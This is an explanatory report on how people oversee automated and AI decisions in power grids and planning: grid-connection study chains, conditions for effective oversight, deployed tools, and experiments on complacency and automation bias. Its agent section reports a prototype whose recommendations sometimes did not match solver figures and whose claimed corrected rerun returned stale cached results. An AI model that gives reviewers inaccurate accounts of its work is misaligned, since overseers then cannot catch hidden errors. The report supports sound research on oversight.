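# Human oversight of automated decisions in critical systems when the intermediate steps go unseen

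## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated decision?

Human oversight means monitoring an automated system, detecting its errors, and changing or stopping what it does. It matters most in critical systems, whose failure can endanger life or interrupt an essential service such as electricity, water or transport. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities covers eleven sectors, including energy, transport, drinking water and public administration (Sharma and Pursiainen, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, 2026). When software does a long stretch of work in one of these sectors, the usual safeguard is a person who approves the result. The EU's AI Act, among other laws, requires human oversight of high-risk AI.

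*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an organisation must deliberately assign the role and train someone for it. It judges oversight effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a signature or a completed checklist is not enough. A person can reduce harm by taking over when the system fails, by catching and overriding wrong outputs, or by relying on the system selectively enough that the two together do better than either alone. Someone who approves finished studies reduces harm mostly by catching wrong outputs.

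### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system needs their approval for each action, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and may intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen match these arrangements to tasks. Restoring service after a failure calls for approval in advance, because a mistake could cause major harm. Steady-state operation can run with a person on the loop. Balancing load on a grid happens within milliseconds, too fast for a person to take part, so safety there depends on limits that engineers build in beforehand.

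If the person does nothing, the work stops when they are in the loop and goes ahead when they are on the loop. Being in the loop is therefore often the stronger form of control. But both terms describe the person's place in the sequence, not what the person has looked at, so an engineer who approves forty studies in an afternoon without opening them is still in the loop.

### A request to connect a power plant

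Suppose a developer wants to connect a new solar farm to the transmission grid. The grid operator has to find out whether the network can take the extra power and what must be built first. Fernandes (2024), in *IEEE Generator Interconnection Workshop in the ERCOT region*, describes how this works at ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. For a plant of 10 megawatts or more, the process takes 18 to 30 months, not counting any construction or supply delays.

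The answer comes from a chain of studies, and every step before the last produces an intermediate result. An intermediate result is anything that arises between the input and the final output, such as an assumption, a data selection, a model state or a partial calculation.

1. Choice of network model. The engineer starts from a base case, a computer model of the grid as planners expect it to look when the plant opens. ERCOT uses 1 July as a cutoff: a plant due on 1 May 2024 goes into the 2024 summer model, and a plant due on 1 July 2024 goes into the 2025 one. Modellers also simplify. In its first-phase studies SPP, the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, leaves out reactive devices (equipment that supports voltage) and gives the cables inside a plant zero impedance. The intermediate result is the prepared model.

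2. Assumed demand and generation. ERCOT studies a summer peak and also a period of low demand with high renewable output. Its screening study generally runs the new plant at 20% above nominal capacity and turns down generators elsewhere to make room. The intermediate result is a list of what each generator produces and what each substation draws.

3. Power flow. A solver computes the voltages and flows across the network at that one operating point. The intermediate result is a table of voltages and line loadings, which the engineer compares with limits. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, an AI system for these studies, requires voltages within 5% of nominal and no equipment above its normal rating.

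4. Contingency (N-1) analysis. This study tests whether the network survives the loss of any single element, by repeating the power flow with each element out of service in turn. The intermediate result is a list of overloads and voltage problems, each with the outage that causes it. ERCOT first identifies lines that would be vulnerable without the new plant, so that it can exclude them. The list thus depends on a judgement about which problems belong to the newcomer. Short-circuit and stability studies then cover fault currents and the seconds after a disturbance.

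5. Reinforcement design. If the plant causes overloads, planners choose works to cure them, perhaps a new line or a larger transformer. The intermediate result is the chosen package, together with the rejected alternatives if anyone has kept them.

6. Cost. Planners price the works and set construction milestones. If ERCOT expects the transmission facilities to cost more than $25 million, it also carries out an economic study. The intermediate result is a priced list of works.

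7. Report. This is the final output. In Shamseldein's system it carries a recommendation to approve or reject the request, or a borderline verdict, with codes for the reasons.

Grid-Mind is an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps using tools, with little or no human direction between them. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) describes another, from the company Grid Agents. This second agent chooses which studies to run and on which state of the network, and established solvers compute every number. This removes most of the worry about arithmetic, but not about choosing the right studies for the right network state and checking the results against the rules, which Huang and colleagues consider harder.

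A correct-looking number is weak evidence that the right study was run, because the same figure can come from the model's memory or from a study of the wrong grid state. Suppose an agent puts the plant due on 1 July 2024 into the 2024 grid model. Each power flow solves properly, the contingency analysis covers every outage, and the costs add up, but the results describe a grid one year out of date. An error like this, which produces a plausible output and no visible failure, is called a silent defect.

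A person reviewing a reinforcement design can also miss unnecessary spending. Huang and colleagues had their agent design works for a 500-megawatt project on a 118-node test network, first alone and then with an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest adequate package. The agent's own packages cost $173.3 million on average and the optimised ones $71.1 million, though both kinds cleared every overload that the project caused. A reviewer who received only the expensive package and a clean contingency result would have had no reason to object, because the waste is visible only when the two packages are compared.

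### How much of the chain the reviewer opens

In end-only review, the person sees only the final output, which for the solar farm is the report. In staged review, the person also checks chosen intermediate results before the work continues. For example, an engineer might confirm the network model and the assumed generation before any power flow runs, and review the overloads before anyone designs works to fix them. Huang and colleagues build such pauses into their system at the points where a person has to make a decision.

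Review can thin over time, whether it happens in stages or only at the end. Thinning means that reviewers examine less of the work per decision while the organisation still records approvals as before. For example, an engineer who used to open six intermediate results for each request might now open one, yet the signature and the monthly count of approvals would look the same. Staged review doesn't prevent this, because a reviewer can click through a pause as easily as through a final page. To find out whether its reviews have thinned, an organisation has to measure what reviewers look at, which an approval log does not record.

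### Four stages that a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the best-known description of how people and machines divide such work. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper uses a ten-point scale for the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, which puts the person in the loop. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead, which is a form of being on the loop. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

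In a connection study, gathering covers the network model and the assumed demand and generation, and analysis covers the power flow and the contingencies. The choice is whether to connect the plant and with which reinforcements, and the action is to issue the offer and commit the works. An engineer who works by hand sees all four stages, even though a solver does the calculations. If an agent takes over the chain but an engineer must still approve the report, gathering and analysis move close to full automation, while the choice stays at level 5. The engineer keeps the same authority but no longer sees two of the four stages, and can only say yes or no to one proposal.

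*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers the same situation in decisions about individuals. Even where a person takes the final decision, the system's output often reflects a series of analytical steps and decisions it has already made. If the person then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation". It advises that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone.

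The four-stage model is limited because decisions in real chains are not confined to one stage. Picking a base case, for example, is part of gathering information, but it is also a decision that can settle the outcome. In an exchange with David Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The model is therefore best used to identify which work has moved to the machine, not to judge whether the person at the end can still do the job.

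### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an automated decision can reliably reduce a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace disregards by default. An unattractive option is still real. The engineer can refuse the solar farm's report, even though doing so may delay the project by months and annoy everyone involved. But if the offer to the developer goes out before the engineer's comments arrive, the engineer has no causal power, regardless of formal authority.

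Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but without enough of it the person cannot tell when to intervene, so the power to do so is of little use. For example, an engineer who does not know which year's model the agent used cannot object if it was the wrong one.

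The condition of self-control requires that the person be able to settle on a course of action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that any normal mind would wander. For this reason, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control to the design of the work and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

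An overseer with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly. Some overseers lack such intentions out of malice, but conflicting duties are probably a more common cause. For example, a planner whose manager counts cleared applications has a reason to approve a doubtful one. Accountability can also weaken an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining their decision.

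The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice perceived a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, and felt less knowledgeable, than participants who had one. This does not prove that they knew less, but it suggests that taking away someone's power to act can also weaken their sense of understanding the situation.

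Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So an organisation that names a reviewer without providing power and knowledge has assigned blame to someone who could not have prevented the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough in a given setting.

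Suppose an engineer can refuse any application, is rested and attentive, and wants the grid to be safe. An agent has run the whole connection study for the solar farm, and the engineer sees only the report. Three of the four conditions hold, but if the agent used the wrong year's model, the engineer has no way to detect the mistake, despite having the power to stop it. The engineer reads the report carefully, finds it sound and signs. This raises the question of whether the person who approves still controls the outcome.

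## How much of infrastructure operation and planning is automated today?

Grid operators have relied on automatic control for decades, and a few now also use AI tools that propose responses to predicted problems. Agents that can run a connection study from start to finish are mostly prototypes, and at the end of 2026 it is probably still rare for an engineer to sign off a study done this way. In nearly all of these cases a person still makes the final choice, so the systems differ mainly in how much of the work that person can see.

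### The automation that operators already rely on

Protection relays act fastest. A relay measures current and voltage at equipment such as a power line. If the readings indicate a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment, typically within about a tenth of a second. Engineers choose the relay's settings beforehand. The operator sees an alarm and an open breaker afterwards and decides when to reconnect the line, although on many overhead lines the first attempt to reconnect is also automatic.

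Automatic generation control works over seconds. It keeps supply and demand in balance within one operator's area by computing the area control error, which in simplified form is

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − target frequency),

where B converts a frequency deviation into megawatts. A positive value means that the area is generating too much, and the software lowers the output of the power plants under its control. It repeats this every few seconds. The operator is on the loop, watching the error and the remaining reserve, and can suspend the control or change which plants take part.

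State estimation is less conspicuous, but much of what an operator sees depends on it. Meters on a large network are noisy, some fail, and some places have none. A state estimator therefore searches for the set of voltages x that best explains the readings, by minimising

Σ wᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))²,

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should show if the voltages were x, and wᵢ is larger for more accurate meters. The software flags or drops readings that fit badly. The operator gets a tidy diagram of the network, and contingency analysis starts from the same estimate. The estimate is thus an intermediate result, and an operator has little reason to inspect the leftover errors while the diagram looks normal.

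None of these three systems proposes a plan. If tomorrow's forecast shows an overloaded line, an operator traditionally works out a remedy from experience and tests it in a simulator. AI tools are now used for this work too.

### Choosing between plans against congestion

Congestion occurs when more power would flow over a line than it can safely carry. Operators can relieve it through redispatch, which means paying some plants to produce less and others to produce more. They can also change the connections inside substations so that power takes a different path. This costs almost nothing, but there are too many possible arrangements for anyone to search by hand.

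TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool to search for workable grid arrangements. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes its first version, which covers nine controllable substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have multiplied. Operators use it in the evening, when they check the next day's forecast. The software first runs a simplified power flow for every permitted arrangement and every time step, with the network intact and with single outages. It drops arrangements that break the limits, prioritises those that stay valid for many hours, and combines them into day-long plans. Each plan balances line loading against the amount of switching differently. The software then groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30, and runs a full contingency analysis on them in the simulator that operators already use.

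The operator sees a table of plans. For each time step, it shows the highest line loading with the network intact and after the worst outage, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open couplers (switches that join two parts of a substation). Values past a warning threshold appear in yellow or red. The operator can open any hour to see the result of each outage, or open a substation to see which switches would change. The operator then chooses a plan. Fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

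TenneT changed this design for the first deployment. Computing new plans every day took too long and risked overloading the operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT instead gave them a fixed shortlist, which the developers update less often, for example once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. Each day the software only reruns the full contingency analysis on that list. TenneT probably gave up some of the possible benefit, but its operators know the plans they are choosing from.

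*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) classes this arrangement as "AI-assisted full human control", as opposed to joint decision-making or control by the AI. It describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, and the deployment of such tools as still at an early stage. It also reports that the tool gave no measure of uncertainty and that operators could not enter their own plan to compare it with the recommended ones.

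For the TU Delft master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. GridOptions was one of many tools on their desks, and they compared its plans with their own judgement. In one incident, the loading of a line rose to 110% although the forecast showed no congestion there. The operator prepared a fallback and waited. When the loading reached 120%, he tested two ways of rerouting the power and found neither adequate. GridOptions draws on forecast data, so it would probably not have shown this overload either.

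Koster noticed that when tools build on one another, each layer condenses the one below, which speeds up planning but takes operators further from details they often need for checking. The operators went back through several systems to compare the forecast with live readings, because they are responsible for what they switch. These observations cover one day at one company, so they cannot show how common this habit is. Control-room staff there had a ready-made list of plans and still checked the information behind it when they had time, but during an emergency they sometimes watched only the bar chart of line loadings.

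Planners at two European transmission operators are trialling a similar tool, ToOp. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut built it to fit a short working window (*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, 2026). Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to find a switching solution, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30. ToOp takes up to 15 minutes, which can leave about half an hour for review in Germany and less than 15 minutes in Belgium. It does not run short-circuit or dynamic-stability checks, so planners have to arrange those separately when needed.

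On one of the test grids, ToOp tried 768,064 arrangements in three minutes using a simplified power flow calculation. On the other, only 16.9% of the candidates from this fast stage passed the full check that follows. About a quarter failed because overloads did not improve as they had seemed to, or because more lines exceeded their limits. Planners never see these failures, and without the full check, most of the options shown to them would be bad.

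ToOp offers several solutions because operators may not prefer the one with the lowest overload. On the second grid, the best arrangement cut the total overload from 2,637 to 905 megawatts by disconnecting two lines or transformers and splitting two substations. Another reached 918 megawatts with the two disconnections alone. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler one, since the 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds a typical forecast error and each extra switching action adds risk.

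Few operators have got even this far. NESO, the British grid operator, reviewed tools of this kind and found that they were used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms. The tools had underdeveloped interfaces and did not connect to the operators' main control systems.

### Rail, air traffic and other grid tools

Railways have had computer support for longer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the Swiss Federal Railways' control system, which monitors trains in real time and suggests alternative routes to dispatchers, and an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway. Learning systems that reschedule many trains at once are still mostly confined to simulation. In air traffic control, people have final responsibility for safety at every stage, from strategic planning to the control desk. Some automated advice covers traffic flows up to seven days ahead,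 which gives staff ample time to review it.

AI for alarms is at an earlier stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a research design in which an AI assistant warns the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its next action. The aim is to avoid handing over a problem only after it has become urgent.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC, already uses AI to review applications to connect to the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), describes HyperQ, a tool made with Google's Tapestry project. HyperQ checks the application documents, for instance for proof that a developer has the right to use the site, and flags possible deficiencies for staff. Khan does not say whether staff also read the documents HyperQ does not flag, where a missed problem could go unnoticed.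 Khan lists outage planning and transformer health as things AI could help with, but rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that other US utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. A maintenance ranking also determines which equipment goes uninspected this year, though it looks modest next to a tool that recommends switching. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. If so, a manager who doubts a ranking cannot find out where it went wrong.

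### Agents that run planning studies

Planning studies allow more time for review than control-room decisions do, but they have many more steps to review. RTE, the French transmission operator, is testing AI agents on such studies. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) describe a planning agent that turns an engineer's question into a list of steps. The engineer approves the list before other agents carry out the steps with RTE's simulation software, then sees a summary and can change the assumptions for another round. The intended design is a form of staged review, in which the agents ask for approval again whenever the study enters a new phase.

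Some of the filtering happens before either the agent or the engineer sees anything. A contingency analysis can produce more results than a language model can take in at once, so the software between the agent and the simulator aggregates them or removes those that seem unimportant. The full results remain available on request, and the system can export a script that an engineer can use to rerun the calculation. It is not yet known whether engineers will use either option. RTE has so far reported only preliminary tests, in which the agent completed a multi-step contingency analysis on standard test networks and on grids of realistic size. It has yet to report measured accuracy or studies with users.

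Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, tested how well an agent of this type performs as tasks become more complex and grids get larger. They built a typical agent from published designs and planned 480 runs: two language models, six tasks, four grid sizes and ten attempts at each combination. A task's level is the number of operations in it that feed into one another. At level 1, the agent finds every node that could host a new 100-megawatt load. At level 3, it adds a load and tests nearby outages one at a time, and at level 6 it tests outages in pairs and proposes remedies. The grids ranged from 100 to 100,000 nodes.

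The agent solved only levels 1 and 2, and only on the grids of 100 and 1,000 nodes. It succeeded in every attempt at these with an OpenAI model, but with a DeepSeek model it failed half of the level 1 attempts because it left out the reactive part of the load, which mainly affects voltage. The agent noticed the omission and ordered a corrected run, but a cache of earlier results treated the new request as identical to the old one and returned the old numbers. A reviewer told only that the agent had found its mistake and rerun the study would have had reason to trust the result more.

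Even when the calculations were correct, the recommendations the agent added, such as the cheapest option, did not always match the solver's figures. At level 3, the version with the OpenAI model focused on working out what a contingency was and never sent one to the solver.

RTE's agent did complete a contingency analysis, probably because it could call a ready-made tool, while the Oak Ridge prototype lacked the necessary helper functions. The surrounding code, not the language models, also caused the failures on the largest grids. A newer version already answers level 1 and 2 questions on 10,000 nodes. The tests describe one prototype in mid-2026, and its limits may not last long. The results are still a reason not to assume that an agent that does well on a small network can handle a real connection study.

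More such tools are being developed. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science and energy, is funding tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. The funding and the partnership do not show that these tools have been deployed, but both concern the series of studies that the solar farm in Texas has to go through.

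So far there are only proposals for how to divide authority in these studies. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, propose that language models coordinate the work and simulators test it, while experts keep control of critical assumptions, safety limits and final conclusions. This is in effect staged review, and they warn that a system that checks only whether the task is complete can leave unreasonable assumptions hidden in the intermediate steps.

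### Land use and permits

In public planning offices, AI mostly prepares documents for officials. In June 2025 the UK government announced Extract, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model to turn old paper planning records into digital map data. In trials with councils, it processed a record in about three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand, and the government aimed to offer it to all councils by spring 2026. Extract does not decide planning applications, but its output, such as the boundary of a conservation area, is an intermediate result in many later decisions. If the tool places that boundary one street too far north, an officer who consults the digital map years later has no obvious reason to check the original drawing.

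PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has been developing for the US Department of Energy, supports environmental reviews of projects that need federal approval. Its tools help staff search earlier reviews and sort public comments by topic. Federal officials still have to write the review and make the decision. But if they read a sorted set of comments instead of the full set, the sorting affects which objections get a proper answer.

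### The case for automation and the warning against it

Grid operators have strong reasons to automate. According to figures cited by Tsybina and colleagues, data centres added 43.8 gigawatts of load in the United States over five years, and another 114.2 gigawatts are planned for 2026 to 2030. Each large load or power plant needs studies before it can connect. TenneT already refuses new or larger connections in a growing number of Dutch regions and regularly postpones maintenance because the grid cannot spare the equipment. In Germany, congestion management cost €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck and colleagues.

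Experts are also short of time. RTE's ten-year development plan combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption, and Picault and Goubet argue that studies experts prepare and run by hand do not scale to this kind of work. The same experts have little time to train newcomers. The grid also changes faster than before because wind and solar output depend on the weather. At TenneT, Koster found that the software updated some forecasts only every one to three hours, which operators considered too slow for real-time decisions.

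All this makes a good case for faster calculation, but not for less review. ToOp's developers set their 15-minute limit partly so that a person would have time to review the proposals. An organisation can also use the time saved to give each engineer more applications, in which case each application gets less review.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper published on 3 December, that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a step that has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually and to leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". They want safeguards now, because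 changes will become harder and more expensive once companies have built their operations around AI.

The claim about displacement is a forecast, and the grid tools now in service do not yet support it. TenneT's operators choose the plan and do the switching, and PJM rejects autonomous operation. The argument about safeguards has better support. If most utilities cannot retrace what their AI systems did, adoption has already outpaced checking in at least that respect. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Operators can also have less opportunity to intervene while keeping the same formal authority, as when a Belgian planner has less than 15 minutes to review an arrangement that software picked from hundreds of thousands.

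At the latest stage each system is known to have reached, the work divides as follows.

| System and status | Step automated | What the person sees | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays (in service) | Detecting a fault and disconnecting equipment | An alarm and an open breaker, afterwards | Settings beforehand; when to restore the equipment |
| Automatic generation control (in service) | Adjusting power plants every few seconds | The control error and remaining reserve | Whether to suspend it; which plants take part |
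| State estimation (in service) | Computing the grid's voltages from meter readings | A consistent diagram of the network | How to respond to the state it shows |
| GridOptions, TenneT (in service) | Finding switching plans and testing them against outages | A fixed shortlist with loadings over the day; details on request | Which plan to use, if any |
| ToOp (on trial at two operators) | Searching for arrangements and checking line loadings | Several arrangements that passed the full check | Which one to use; whether to run further studies |
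| HyperQ, PJM (in service) | Checking connection applications | Possible deficiencies | What to do about them |
| RTE's study agents (early tests) | Planning, running and summarising a study | The proposed steps, then a summary; full results on request | Whether to approve the steps; assumptions; conclusions |
| Oak Ridge's planning agent (benchmarks only) | Siting and capacity studies | The agent's answer | No operational decision yet |
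| Extract (council trials in 2025) | Turning planning records into map data | A digital boundary | Whether to accept it; later, the planning application |
| PermitAI (in development in 2025) | Searching past reviews and sorting comments | Search results and grouped comments | The content of the review and the permit |

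## Why do people who monitor automation miss its errors?

In most of the systems described so far, safety depends on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Experiments show that people often miss these errors even when the evidence is on their screen. They check less after a long run of steady results, defer to recommendations, overlook rare events, and lose track of the process or lose the skill to judge it. Distinguishing these causes is useful because a remedy for one may not help with another.

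### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process industries such as chemicals and power. Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

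Taking over from automation requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but someone out of practice may make it swing back and forth around the target, and then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Finding the fault takes knowledge of the process. People acquire that knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they rarely use it.

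The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge observes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. By then, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

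A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and using more factors. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should tell which ones to accept.

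If the argument is right, the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned through years of manual control, and that their successors would not have those skills.

In the article, Bainbridge reasons from other people's studies and runs no tests of her own, and only part of her argument applies to approving planning studies. An engineer reviewing the solar farm's connection study has days rather than seconds, and can rerun a power flow. Bainbridge accepts that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The half-hour limit applies to watching displays, not to reading reports. But her points about lost practice and about judging a system that outperforms the person judging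 it do not depend on speed, so they also apply in a planning office.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed.

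For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with a varying one. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so consistent performance, and not only good performance, may lead people to stop checking.

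When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore did not reflect a general inability to monitor. People with several tasks apparently shifted their attention away from the one the machine was already doing. An engineer with one connection study to review and a free morning is more likely to catch an error than one who also has to answer developers and attend meetings. The experiment covers only two hours of work, so it cannot show how checking changes over months.

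### Automation bias

A complacent person doesn't look at the evidence, while someone with automation bias may look at it and still follow the machine, whether it makes a recommendation or reports nothing. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

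*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the standard experiment. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

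The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 (3%) for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown they were wrong, and 23% followed all six.

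Participants thought the aid was about 82% reliable on average, when it was 94% reliable, so overrating it does not explain their errors. Their sense of responsibility may be a better explanation. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. These correlations do not establish whether the feeling or the errors came first. An engineer who believes that the agent's built-in checks have covered the contingencies is in a similar position to those participants.

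Over all 100 events, the group with the automated aid gave more correct responses than the group without it, 88.7 against 83.7. It gave about 11 more on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. The published abstract's statement that people without automation outperformed those with it holds only for those 12 events. The aid was therefore worth having only if a mistake on one of them did less than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake on an ordinary event. In a critical system the ratio could easily be higher, for instance if ordinary mistakes cause delays but a mistake when the aid fails leaves an overloaded line unnoticed.

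Some obvious remedies did not help in a follow-up experiment with 144 students that Skitka describes in the same report. Pairs made as many errors as people working alone, although both members had to monitor the display. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect, and neither did telling participants during training that they must verify the instructions. Teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omissions unchanged. This difference is plausible because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, whereas an engineer has no prompt to look for a contingency that an agent leaves out of its report.

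Similar behaviour occurs with current AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. This suggests that reviewers may also miss more errors in workplaces where approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

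### Errors that are rare

People miss rare things even when no machine is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find a target among other objects and varied how often one was present. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

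In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists at a hospital because laboratory volunteers have little at stake. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 specialists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the specialists later read all 100 in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

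Readers in the laboratory saw cancer more often than in the clinic, but they also knew that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. A fully controlled version is impossible because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer. The result is therefore strong evidence that trained people miss more in ordinary work than in a test, but somewhat weaker evidence that rarity alone explains the difference.

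Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a target, which is sensible in most of life but harmful in screening. Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many misses happen because people get used to answering "absent" and do so before they can stop themselves. Searchers in their experiment often corrected these errors when they had the chance, but later work found that people still often miss some kinds of rare target when they can correct their answers.

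A newer explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Accuracy fell when people's minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets. The participants worked online on a very dull task and reported on their own attention, so this may not hold for engineers reading about a real project. If it does, more interesting work would help more than reminders about how serious a miss can be.

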